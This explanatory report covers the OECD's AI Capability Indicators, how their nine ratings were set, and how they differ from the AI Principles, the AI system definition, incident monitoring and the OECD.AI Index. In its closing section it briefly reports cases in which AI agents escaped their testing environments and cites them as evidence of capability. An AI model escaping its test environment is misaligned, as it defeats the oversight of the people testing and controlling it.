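# The OECD's AI and the Future of Skills project and its place in OECD AI policy work

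## The OECD bodies that work on AI and where the skills project sits

AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS) is a research project of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It assesses what artificial intelligence and robots can do, using scales based on human abilities, so that education and labour ministries can judge what the technology means for schools and jobs. The project's main product is a set of nine such scales, the AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD published in beta in June 2025. AIFS developed in the education part of the organisation. The OECD's better-known work on AI, including its AI Principles and its AI Policy Observatory, comes from another directorate and is overseen by other committees.

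The OECD is an intergovernmental body in Paris with 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. Its governing Council can adopt Decisions that bind members, but on AI it has chosen a Recommendation, which commits governments politically and has no legal force. Much of the organisation's influence comes from comparing countries. Its staff collect statistics using common definitions, organise reviews in which governments examine one another's policies, and publish results country by country. The best-known example is PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science every few years. Germany's weak results in the first round, published in 2001, shocked the country into a long series of school reforms that no treaty required.

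AIFS is part of the Centre for Educational Research and Innovation (CERI), which belongs to the Directorate for Education and Skills but has its own Governing Board of countries. In the foreword to *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), Andreas Schleicher, the director for education and skills, credited that board with developing and guiding the programme and thanked the German labour ministry for a grant. The OECD published the volume under its Secretary-General's responsibility, with a notice that the opinions in it do not necessarily reflect members' official views. A CERI report therefore has a lower standing than a Council Recommendation, which governments negotiate and adopt.

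The Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation staffs the other line of work, which covers the Observatory (OECD.AI), the AI Principles and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). National officials oversee its digital work through the Digital Policy Committee and, on AI, a Working Party on AI Governance. The Council adopted the Principles in May 2019, and the OECD describes them as the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

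### From a pilot study to the indicators

By the mid-2010s, economists were estimating how many jobs computers could take over. In the study that drew the most attention, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then extrapolated from the answers to about 700. OECD staff later objected that the AI researchers had worked from one-line task descriptions and had to judge whole occupations, when AI might be able to do some of an occupation's tasks but not others.

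Stuart Elliott, who later led AIFS, took a narrower approach in a 2016 pilot, published in 2017 as *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*. He used questions from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, a test of literacy, numeracy and problem solving that is part of the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). A group of computer scientists judged whether existing technology could answer each question, and some of them also judged what technology could answer ten years later. Their combined judgements placed computers on the same scale as adults. Elliott could then count the workers who use these skills every day at or below the level projected for computers.

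A test question is concrete, so experts don't have to guess what a job involves. But the pilot also showed that the method could mislead, because developers can often train a system to answer one particular item without making it able to handle similar ones. The same item may also test different things in people and machines. Counting the objects in a picture is simple numeracy for an adult, while for a computer the hard part is identifying the objects.

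CERI launched AIFS in 2019 to extend the pilot to the full range of skills people use at work and in daily life. Schleicher described the aim as a "PISA for AI". PISA links schooling to skills, and PIAAC links skills to work. A regular assessment of AI would link the same skills to AI.

In October 2020 the project brought psychologists and computer scientists together online to look for a suitable list of skills and tests to go with it. In their papers, which make up most of Volume 1, they noted that human tests rarely cover abilities that nearly all healthy adults have, such as finding their way through a complex space or understanding the basic rules of how the world works. AI systems may lack these abilities. A high score on one task also does not show that a machine has the general ability it would suggest in a person. Volume 1 proposed combining human tests with computer science benchmarks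 and realistic work tasks. The project planned pilot work for 2021 and a systematic assessment of all capabilities for 2022 and 2023, but it did not keep to this timetable and spent both 2021 and 2022 looking for a method that worked.

The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) describes that search. The team first returned to the adult skills test, PIAAC. Experts rated its literacy and numeracy questions again in December 2021, and the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) reported the results. Expected AI performance in literacy had risen since 2016, as five years of progress in language processing would suggest. Expected performance in numeracy had fallen slightly, a result that Elliott did not find plausible in *Project goals, constraints and next steps*. The experts had different systems in mind, with some rating a single system that would have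 to handle tables, graphs and images, and others assuming a narrow program for each type of question.

So the team rewrote the instructions. Experts now saw examples from the test and judged whether a hypothetical system, trained for that domain with current techniques, could answer the remaining questions. The team used this wording in a 2022 online survey on PISA science questions, and four specialists in quantitative reasoning tried it on the numeracy test. The combined science ratings closely matched the performance of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released that autumn, on the same questions. This is decent evidence that a panel can judge how AI will do on a school test.

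The tests were still a poor measure of AI, for reasons that better wording could not fix. Experts largely agreed when they described AI's abilities in words, but disagreed about individual questions. Rating one test took several hours, and Elliott estimated that probably several hundred people worldwide were qualified to do it. The AI researchers raised a more basic objection. Examiners design these tests to bring out differences between people that matter for decisions about people, but other differences may matter for AI. The match with GPT-3.5 does not resolve this objection, because it shows only that the panel got the score right.

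Tests used to certify people for an occupation raised other problems. In July 2022, 12 experts rated 13 tasks from such tests, such as a nurse moving a paralysed patient or an administrative assistant summarising a set of e-mails. The AI experts did not always know the work well enough to see what would make it hard, and each task required many abilities at once. But in explaining their ratings, they repeatedly named abilities that AI still lacked, so in September the team asked them to rate those abilities separately. The rating scales were too abstract, and experts confused the level AI had reached with the level the task required, but most found it a helpful way to think.

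That left the benchmarks developers already use to test their systems. Hundreds existed, but they were not organized in a common way, most lacked a sound comparison with people, and a benchmark stops being informative once AI systems can pass it. The computer scientists Anthony Cohn and José Hernández-Orallo developed criteria for selecting good benchmarks and tried the criteria on 36 of them.

Elliott concluded that the project needed both benchmarks and expert judgement. Experts have to assess tasks that are far beyond AI, which have no benchmarks yet, and tasks that AI solved long ago, which are no longer tested. For tasks under active research, test results are more reliable than the opinions of experts who may not have seen the newest systems, but experts still have to choose the tests and interpret the results. In 2023 the project therefore stopped trying to score AI on existing tests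 and began to write its own scales, few enough that a non-specialist could read them much like inflation or unemployment figures.

The OECD released the nine scales on 3 June 2025. PISA and PIAAC play only a small part in them. In *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, the OECD values such assessments mainly for the ideas they offer for new tests designed for AI. The European Union joined Germany as a funder at this stage, helping to pay for the OECD's (2025) technical report on the indicators.

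### OECD.AI and the Global Partnership on AI

While CERI was trying out methods, the OECD launched OECD.AI in 2020 as part of its other line of AI work. OECD.AI is a public website where governments can look up data and analysis on AI and see what other governments are doing about it. Its Policy Navigator is a database of policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, according to the OECD (2025). National contact points add entries, and OECD analysts update them. The site also has a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and a monitor that tracks press reports of AI incidents.

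GPAI began separately. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it in 2020 to promote the responsible development and use of AI with the help of outside experts (OECD, *About our work, partnerships and governance*). The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. According to GPAI's concept note for the merger (GPAI, 2024), members tried to negotiate a new agreement, failed, and settled for a six-month extension. GPAI could then either keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's AI work and keep its name. Its Executive Council chose the merger in March 2024. The note gives lower costs and less duplication among the reasons, but the expiring hosting agreement clearly forced GPAI to choose.

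The two sides announced the merger in New Delhi in July 2024. The partnership began with 44 countries, the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore (OECD, 2024). OECD members and non-members have equal standing in it.

Ministers meet in the GPAI Council, which gives general direction and endorses results. The Plenary meets at least twice a year and makes most of the decisions. It adopts the programme of work and the budget, admits new members, and approves reports before they can carry the GPAI name, all by consensus. A Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions but makes none itself. A community of more than 500 experts sits below these bodies, with three national centres at its core: CEIMIA in Montreal, Inria in Paris and NICT in Tokyo. The centres can propose and lead practical projects. They have seats on the Steering Group but are non-voting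 observers in the Plenary.

Canada, France and Japan fund their own centres. The country that chairs the Council normally pays for hosting its meeting, and new members owe annual dues of EUR 20,000. The Plenary oversees the partnership's regular budget, which follows OECD rules.

The Council met again in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, which brought the membership to 46 countries plus the European Union. The co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026) lists the projects that ministers singled out. They want wider tracking of public policies, with live data on computing capacity and AI investment, and more companies taking part in the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary code of conduct that grew out of the G7. The list also includes AI agents, the catalogue of tools, AI in agriculture, and a policy toolkit that GPAI is developing with non-member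 countries. The AI Capability Indicators are not on the list.

### What connects the two lines

The firmest link is German funding. Germany's Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs supports the OECD's programme on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills (AI-WIPS), which several directorates share. Volume 1 names AIFS as the programme's work stream on assessing AI and robotics capabilities, and the OECD repeated the affiliation in the acknowledgements of Volume 2. The German support also allows OECD.AI to house AI-WIPS, according to the programme's entry in the OECD Policy Navigator. AIFS is therefore an education project that formally belongs to a programme housed on the science directorate's platform.

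This link covers funding and programme, while supervision has stayed with CERI. In the acknowledgements to the 2025 indicators, the OECD credits the head of CERI and a colleague with oversight and thanks the CERI Governing Board for its support. The acknowledgements do not mention GPAI.

AI-WIPS has also featured the project at its conferences. The agenda of the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills Conference 2024* (2024) presented the indicators as part of the programme and scheduled a 45-minute preview of the social interaction scale on 12 December, half a year before the full release. The next session that afternoon covered AI incidents, a subject from the OECD.AI side. The programme's conference returned to the indicators on 1 April 2026, in the OECD's session *AI’s Implications for work* (2026), alongside a database of their implications for occupations.

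Other connections are informal. CERI published its early volumes in its own series, Educational Research and Innovation. The 2026 measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, which builds on the indicators, appeared instead in the OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers (OECD, 2026). Colleagues working on the labour market were already publishing there. *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market* (Green, 2024), for example, reported on employers' demand for skills. Sharing a series makes the work easier to find but gives neither group control over the other's results. Staff also pool material when a report needs it. The *Artificial Intelligence Review of Germany* (OECD, 2024), for example, draws on both OECD.AI and AI-WIPS.

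The loosest tie is a shared purpose, as the OECD recommends the indicators as particularly valuable for putting the Council's AI Recommendation into practice. Judging by the February 2026 list, the ministers who meet in GPAI have not yet made the indicators a priority.

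## What the AI Capability Indicators measure and how the ratings are set

The indicators rate AI capabilities. The OECD uses "capability" for a basic type of thing that AI can do, such as language or vision, and "ability" for a basic type of thing that people can do. Most tasks, such as summarising a set of e-mails, draw on several capabilities at once, and a job consists of many tasks. A benchmark score records how one system did on one set of questions, so it is at best evidence of a capability. A language model might pass a medical exam and still be unable to examine a patient or do the rest of a doctor's job.

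The OECD's indicators describe AI by a handful of capabilities, which are easier to keep track of than the tasks labour economists usually break work into. The OECD argues that a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, too many to give a clear picture of AI, and that a new technique may help with one part of a task but not another.

Benchmark results are hard for officials to use. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. That score doesn't show whether the model is ready for use throughout the economy.

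The OECD also expects its scales to last because human abilities, unlike benchmarks, hardly change. A scale that ends at full human performance should therefore stay informative until AI reaches that level. This reasoning is convincing for the top of each scale but less so for the lower levels, because experts placed those according to what AI had and had not managed by 2024.

### The nine ratings

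The ratings date from November 2024. The table gives them with the main evidence that the OECD describes for each.

| Scale | Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Benchmarks for half of about 40 standard types of language task |
| Social interaction | 2 | Analysis of well-known systems; few benchmarks exist |
| Problem solving | 2 | Five to ten benchmarks per level, plus human tests and example systems |
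| Creativity | 3 | Example systems; no comprehensive benchmark exists |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Three benchmarks, with an estimate of what each question demands |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analysis of how systems work |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications and judgements on 32 component skills |
| Manipulation | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks, mostly simple ones |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Literature, workshops and interviews with researchers |

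Metacognition here means judging one's own reasoning, including knowing what one doesn't know. Manipulation means handling objects. Robotic intelligence combines the perception, movement and thought that let a robot act on its own.

Every rating is a 2 or a 3, which the OECD calls an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. The drafters put the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining steps at the upper levels, so the state of the art was certain to be rated near the middle. A 3 for both vision and language therefore does not mean that AI is equally close to human ability in both.

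Each rating describes the best that any kind of AI can do, and different systems lead on different indicators, so the nine ratings don't describe a single system. The rating of 3 for creativity reflects systems such as AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself board games and found strategies that surprised experts. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were typically at level 2. On social interaction, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both reached level 2 with nearly opposite strengths. GPT-4o had a good social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was much worse at solving social problems. Some products also perform below the ratings. Apple's assistant Siri was a low level 2 on language when the best chatbots were at 3.

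### How the experts reach a rating

A core group of about 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales. Team sizes varied widely. Fourteen people are credited with the social interaction scale, while Elena Messina wrote the manipulation scale by herself.

Each team of experts first asked what makes a task in its field hard for AI. It then described five levels that differ in kind, from problems AI solved long ago to the full human ability. For the middle levels, the experts matched the level descriptions to standard benchmarks, which often exist there. For the higher levels, where tests are often missing, they drew on competitions, individual systems and their own judgement. They also judged whether existing tests supported the claims people made from them. The rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably.

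The vision team's ratings show how this rule works. Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, many were at levels 1 and 3, three were at level 4 and none was at level 5. The team also rated 32 component skills, such as motion detection, based on the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. Both exercises supported a rating of level 3. The three applications at level 4 did not raise the rating because their performance was not yet reliable enough.

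For metacognition, José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen used a more quantitative method. They estimated how much self-monitoring each benchmark question demands and compared language models' performance with those estimates. They then used general benchmarks to check that they were not just measuring question difficulty. They rated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3", which became a 2 in the overview. Both models were more than a year old when the OECD closed its ratings.

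Twenty-five researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the scales in late 2024. Some judged whether the whole set was comprehensive, and others examined the scale in their own field.

### Problem solving, level by level

The computer scientist Kenneth Forbus and the psychologist Patrick Kyllonen wrote the problem-solving scale. They identified four sources of difficulty: the type of solution a problem requires, the range of alternatives to consider, the expert knowledge involved, and the work of turning a situation into a model and interpreting the result. The first two separated hard problems from easy ones in early AI. Most of the remaining difficulty comes from the other two, according to the OECD's published scale.

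At level 1, someone has already specified the problem in exact terms, such as equations or logical constraints. The system can plan, schedule, look for inconsistencies in data, or diagnose a straightforward illness from test results.

At level 2, the problem is still stated in the standard concepts of a field, but the system has to combine calculation with qualitative reasoning about space and time. It can work out which states a situation might pass through and predict how the situation will develop.

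At Level 3, the system itself turns a description in everyday language into a structured model, as a pupil does with a word problem in mathematics. This level also includes social and ethical questions, provided someone states them directly.

At level 4, a system follows what is happening in a complex social setting, identifies what needs solving without being told, and develops an approach. It can handle everyday common-sense problems and some professional problems in medicine, law or journalism, and it learns from experience.

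Level 5, which the authors call aspirational, covers unstructured problems that involve several fields, complicated social relations and effects on other problems. One example is noticing that someone is being bullied.

Higher levels on the scale mainly require a system to formulate more of the problem for itself, not necessarily to do harder mathematics. A hospital's staff rota illustrates this, though the example is not from the scale. A level 1 system could fill the rota from a table of shifts and rules, and a level 3 system could do so from a ward manager's e-mail. A level 4 system would notice unprompted that the night shift keeps losing staff and would find out why.

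The overall rating of 2 is for symbolic systems, programs that apply explicit rules to explicit symbols. They include planners, which find a series of actions to reach a goal, and model checkers, which test whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state. In narrow fields such as logistics, these systems do better than any person. Language models could accept a problem in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but Forbus and Kyllonen found them brittle and "more at level 1" in the kinds of problems they could handle. In a June 2025 post, the project team simply put them at level 1.

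The experts took into account an early version of o1, one of the first reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The experts still considered it too brittle because it hallucinated, meaning that it presented false statements as fact.

The OECD rated language models 3 on the language scale despite their hallucinations. It placed them at the threshold between levels 2 and 3, and chose the higher rating because they met most of the level 3 description. Elsewhere in the same report, the OECD sets a stricter standard, under which AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the capability up to that level. Language would probably have been rated 2 by that standard. A one-level difference is large when every rating is a 2 or a 3, so a revised edition needs a single rule for assigning levels.

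### What the reviewers criticised

The OECD acknowledges several weaknesses raised in the peer review, the most serious being a lack of tests. Researchers have measured language and vision for decades, but social interaction and creativity have no comparable formal assessments. The project's long-term aim is to fill these gaps with its own testing programme. Existing AI evaluations also often fail to predict real-world performance, as guest author Lee Tiedrich notes in the OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), drawing on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. This supports the project's decision not to copy benchmark scores directly into its ratings, but that decision also makes the ratings depend heavily on who sits on the panel.

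The scales also compare AI with different groups of people. A level 5 system matches human vision on the vision scale, a skilled human on the manipulation scale, and world-class creators on the creativity scale, where the general population reaches only level 4. The OECD plans either to make these comparisons consistent or to keep differences where they have a purpose. Keeping differences makes sense for some scales, because almost everyone can see well but very few people can write an international bestseller. But readers would then need to know which standard applies, because the rating alone does not show it.

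Several scales also overlap. The upper levels of problem solving require emotional understanding and rapport, which are also part of social interaction, so a system that was excellent at engineering but very bad with people could not get beyond level 3 on problem solving. Full social interaction requires language, problem solving and a body. The project has promised to manage such overlaps, add further capabilities and take account of systems made up of several AI agents.

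The scales differ on the level at which AI should overcome hallucination. The knowledge, learning and memory scale places the solution at level 5. The language scale places critical thinking at level 5, but the metacognition scale places critical evaluation of one's knowledge at level 3. The OECD attributes this to different views of how hard the problem is and says that future versions may need to harmonise them. It also expects many researchers to disagree with its ratings and invites them to get in touch.

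The project's technical report, published in November 2025, responds to early comments from computer scientists and policy makers. It also contains a draft scale for consciousness, which the team had left out of the beta. The OECD mentions the omission in its summary of the report but gives no reason. The most likely reason is that the scale could not serve the same purpose as the others. Experts can observe whether a robot sets a table, but they have no agreed way to tell whether a machine has experiences, and employers do not need to know this to judge whether it can do the work. The draft has already caused some confusion, with the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform counting ten indicators instead of nine in its summary of the report.

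### The ratings two years later

The ratings were seven months old when the OECD released them and two years old by December 2026. They leave out the AI agents of 2025, as well as OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, more advanced reasoning models that the team promised to rate in the next edition.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

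The hypothesis is a problem in the standard concepts of mathematics, which puts it at level 2 on the OECD's scale. A language model that can help prove it is clearly above level 1. But the proof is weak evidence for anything above level 2, because mathematicians had stated the problem exactly and solving it took no social or common-sense reasoning. It is also a single result, which Alpöge helped to guide, and the rating rule requires reliability. The computer check guarantees that the finished proof is correct, but it doesn't show how often Claude went wrong along the way, or would go wrong in a field without such a check. Still, the experts had already judged that language models could handle the everyday language of level 3, and had rated them lower because they were brittle. A new panel would probably put them at level 3 for mathematics and science, but would need other evidence for social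 and ethical problems.

The proof contradicts the OECD's reasoning on creativity more directly. The 2025 overview said that language models could not produce work substantially different from existing human knowledge, and a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859 is such work. The proof does not reach level 5, where an AI system decides for itself what to create.

The knowledge scale has a bigger problem, because its examples and definitions now conflict. Scientific research is one of its examples of a level 5 task, and Claude has now contributed to research in mathematics. But level 4 requires a system that keeps learning through contact with the world, and producing a proof is not evidence of such learning. The drafters seem to have assumed that AI would need human-like learning before it could do research, so the levels are in the wrong order if a model can do research without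 it.

The proof has no bearing on social interaction, vision, manipulation or robotic intelligence. It is weak evidence on metacognition, because a finished proof does not show how well the model judged its own reasoning along the way. The ratings in these five areas need new evidence.

### What has become of the update plan

When it released the indicators, the OECD planned to work out an updating method during 2025 and carry out the first update at the beginning of 2026. A panel of experts, recruited in 2025 and modelled on a University of Chicago panel of economists, would answer monthly questions from 2026 on capabilities that public benchmarks miss. Also in 2026, other expert groups would study research plans to see where breakthroughs might come, and a workshop would discuss which levels most needed new tests. Development of those tests would start in 2027.

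The OECD had not published revised ratings by early December 2026. In its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which was receiving comments in February 2026, the team still called the indicators a beta version and named keeping them up to date as one of its two priorities for the year. It has made more progress on the other priority, linking the indicators to job tasks, and released the OECD measure of occupations' exposure to AI in May. In June, the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed that measure among its publications but no new edition of the ratings. The OECD page for AI-WIPS still presented the original indicators on 23 November.

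Neither page mentions the monthly panel, the study of breakthroughs or the workshop. The only part of the plan that clearly exists is an online repository, where researchers can submit benchmarks for the OECD and its experts to consider in future updates. Work on the new tests was not due to begin before 2027.

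## How the indicators differ from the AI Principles, the AI system definition and incident tracking

The capability indicators rate how close the best AI comes to human abilities. The OECD's other AI instruments have different purposes. The AI Principles set out how people should develop and use AI, and the definition of an AI system determines which systems the Principles cover. The incident work tracks harm, and the OECD.AI Index compares countries. These instruments are easy to confuse, especially the indicators and the Index, which the OECD also presents as a measure of "AI capabilities".

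### The AI Principles

The Principles are a standard of conduct. In the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Council lists five of them:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
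- accountability

The principles apply mainly to "AI actors", the people and organisations that build, deploy or operate AI. The Council also makes five recommendations to governments: invest in AI research, foster the data and computing that AI needs, create suitable rules, prepare workers, and co-operate internationally.

The Council has revised the text twice since adopting it in May 2019. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system. In May 2024 it added passages on disinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and called for ways to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The next report to the Council on how governments are applying the text is due within five years of the 2024 revision. Capability ratings become outdated much faster than a code of conduct, which can go five years without an update.

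By July 2026 the OECD counted 47 adherents. The Principles themselves measure nothing.

The Principles come closest to the skills project in their fourth recommendation to governments, on human capacity and the labour market. The AIFS team's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* cites the Recommendation for the importance of understanding AI's influence on the job market. In the Council's more practical wording, governments should "prepare for the transformation of the world of work and of society", chiefly through training, support for displaced workers and talks with employers and unions. The citation is fair, because governments need some idea of what AI will be able to do in order to prepare well.

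The Council asked governments to encourage internationally comparable indicators of "AI research, development and deployment", which they could do by counting publications, investment and the firms that use AI. It did not ask anyone to rate AI capabilities. The word "capabilities" appears under transparency, where the Council asks AI actors to help people understand what AI systems can and cannot do. The Council also gave the task of developing measurement to the Digital Policy Committee, which does not supervise CERI. The indicators support the Recommendation, but it did not require the OECD to create them.

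### The definition of an AI system

Under the 2023 wording, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input what output to produce. The output may be a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or content such as text and images, and it can affect either the physical world or a virtual one. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems vary in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. The Council added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, and replaced "real" with "physical" to match other international texts.

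Lawmakers are the main users of the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD lists the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among those that use it in laws, regulations or guidance. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same wording, and its definition helps determine whether the Act covers a product.

The definition only separates AI systems from everything else, so a spam filter and the most advanced language model both qualify. Autonomy concerns how much a system does without a person and doesn't measure how well the system does it. A crude trading program that acts entirely alone is more autonomous than an excellent medical model that only drafts advice for a doctor.

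The indicators use the OECD's definition of an AI system, which appears in a note to the OECD report's executive summary. The education and science directorates therefore share the same subject. The definition determines which systems count as AI, and the scales rank what those systems can do.

### Incidents and hazards

The incident work classifies events by whether they led to harm or plausibly could. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss.

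These definitions are broad enough to cover psychological harm and deliberate misuse, and a developer can cause an incident before releasing a model by training it on copyrighted work. A serious incident involves death or comparably severe damage, although Perset and Aranda left each country to decide what counts as serious. They drew on more than 30 existing frameworks and on the EU's draft AI Act, but according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

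The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor applies the definitions to news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that report the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes a summary and records details such as the country and the type of harm. Of about 1,000 AI events a day, around 10 are classed as incidents or hazards according to one OECD figure, and 30 according to another.

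The monitor can only find what journalists report. The OECD acknowledges that its cases are probably a subset of the total and does not independently verify the stories. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so coverage of a court case months later is likely to appear as a separate incident. It also changed its method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older cases, which makes long-run comparisons risky.

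*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) also notes that news-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms. A rising incident count can mean that the press is paying more attention, that more people are using AI, or that each use has become more dangerous. According to OECD figures, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. If incidents at firms had doubled over the same period, AI might have become no more dangerous per firm using it.

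Even a careful count of entries can be misleading, because some entries concern one person and others summarise many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a separate collection based on news reports, for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that these represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

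The OECD monitor listed about 13,664 incidents and hazards in late February 2026. Its staff noted that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news. That month, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It found that some themes took a growing share of coverage, some came and went, and some declined. A theme's share can decline even while its number of cases grows. That November, the OECD compared 15 themes in German-language media with global trends.

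The OECD wants people to report incidents directly so that it depends less on the press. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a form with 29 criteria, chosen from 88 in four existing frameworks. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's role in the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The optional criteria include the system's task, its degree of autonomy and the AI Principles involved. GPAI approved the framework in December 2024.

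The form is meant for national authorities as well as the monitor, and it does not replace any country's reporting rules. Mengesha and colleagues found in May 2026 that only the EU and California required reports of AI incidents, with New York due to follow in 2027. The OECD was still developing open submissions to the monitor in December 2026.

None of the 29 criteria covers how capable the system was. The person reporting can name the product and its version but does not have to. Without that information, an analyst cannot tell whether the harm involved one of the best systems available or one that was years out of date.

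### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD.AI Index, released in February 2026, is the instrument most easily confused with the indicators. The OECD (2026) describes it as a way to measure "national AI capabilities" and progress in carrying out the Recommendation. It combines 28 indicators for OECD member countries, grouped under the five recommendations to governments, which cover areas such as research, infrastructure, skills and policy.

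In the Index, "capabilities" means a country's ability to develop, use and govern AI. If a new model raised the language rating from 3 to 4, the new rating would apply to every country, and the Index might not change. Portugal's Index score could rise if it trained many more AI specialists, without changing any of the nine capability ratings. People in a country that scores poorly on the Index can still use the best models through an ordinary subscription.

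The names add to the confusion, because the OECD's Policy Navigator lists the nine scales as the "AI Capabilities Indicators", and an official who searches for "AI capabilities" could easily open the wrong product. The Index is closer to what the Council asked for in its 2019 Recommendation, which was evidence on how far governments have put the Recommendation into practice.

### An invented case: the triage assistant

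Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to question arriving patients and recommend how urgently a nurse should see them. A man describes his chest pain vaguely, in his second language. The assistant rates him non-urgent, a busy nurse accepts the rating, and he suffers lasting heart damage while he waits. This invented case shows what each instrument would contribute.

| Instrument | What it would record |
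|---|---|
| AI system definition | The assistant is AI, because it infers a recommendation from the patient's answers |
| AI Principles | No record, but a standard for judging the hospital and the developer |
| Incident definitions | An incident, probably a serious one |
| Incidents monitor | An entry, if a news outlet covers the case |
| Reporting framework | The assistant's role, the severity and the physical harm, if someone files a report |
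| OECD.AI Index | Nothing |
| Capability indicators | Nothing |

If the nurse had noticed the mistake in time, the case would have been a near miss, which counts as a hazard, and newspapers would have been much less likely to report it. On the reporting form, the submitter can account for the nurse's part by selecting overreliance or human error as well as a direct fault in the system. Under the Principles, an investigator would ask whether the assistant was safe in foreseeable use, whether staff could effectively oversee it, and whether it worked equally well for people speaking a second language.

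The indicators could have helped before the hospital bought the assistant. On the problem-solving scale, diagnosing a straightforward illness from test results is at level 1, while professional problems in medicine first appear at level 4. AI was rated at level 2 in November 2024. A manager who knew this would have had good reason to doubt that any AI could reliably interpret a frightened patient's vague account.

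After the injury, the indicators would help little. They describe the general state of the art, and the OECD warns that a particular system may lack some of the abilities at a given level. They don't cover whether the hospital tested this product on its own patients, how many patients the nurse had to see, or who was responsible for the decision. A higher rating would not settle these questions. A better assistant would make fewer mistakes, but staff might check it less often, and more hospitals would buy it.

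### Linking incident data and capability ratings

Incident reports could help check the ratings, because most of the experts' evidence comes from research rather than everyday use of AI. If reports showed AI repeatedly failing at tasks rated as solved on the scales, a panel would have reason to review the ratings.

However, incident reports alone cannot establish reliability because they leave out the successes. Ten dangerous mistakes would be alarming in 100 triage decisions but much less so in ten million. Mengesha and colleagues recommend defining the exposed group before counting the harm. The hospital would therefore measure what share of the patients the assistant assesses each year are wrongly rated as non-urgent. Someone would also have to find out why each mistake happened, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an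 early stage.

Many incidents also happen because AI works well. In February 2026 the monitor listed lawsuits that Meta had filed in Brazil over health fraud using deepfakes of celebrities. Convincing fake videos are harmful in this case, but they are also evidence of capability. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) cites recent cases in which AI agents escaped their testing environments, and these are evidence of capability too. Subtracting points for every incident would therefore lower ratings even when the incident showed what AI can do. One escape shows that a system can do something, but not that it can do it reliably, so a panel would have reason to investigate but not enough evidence to raise a rating.

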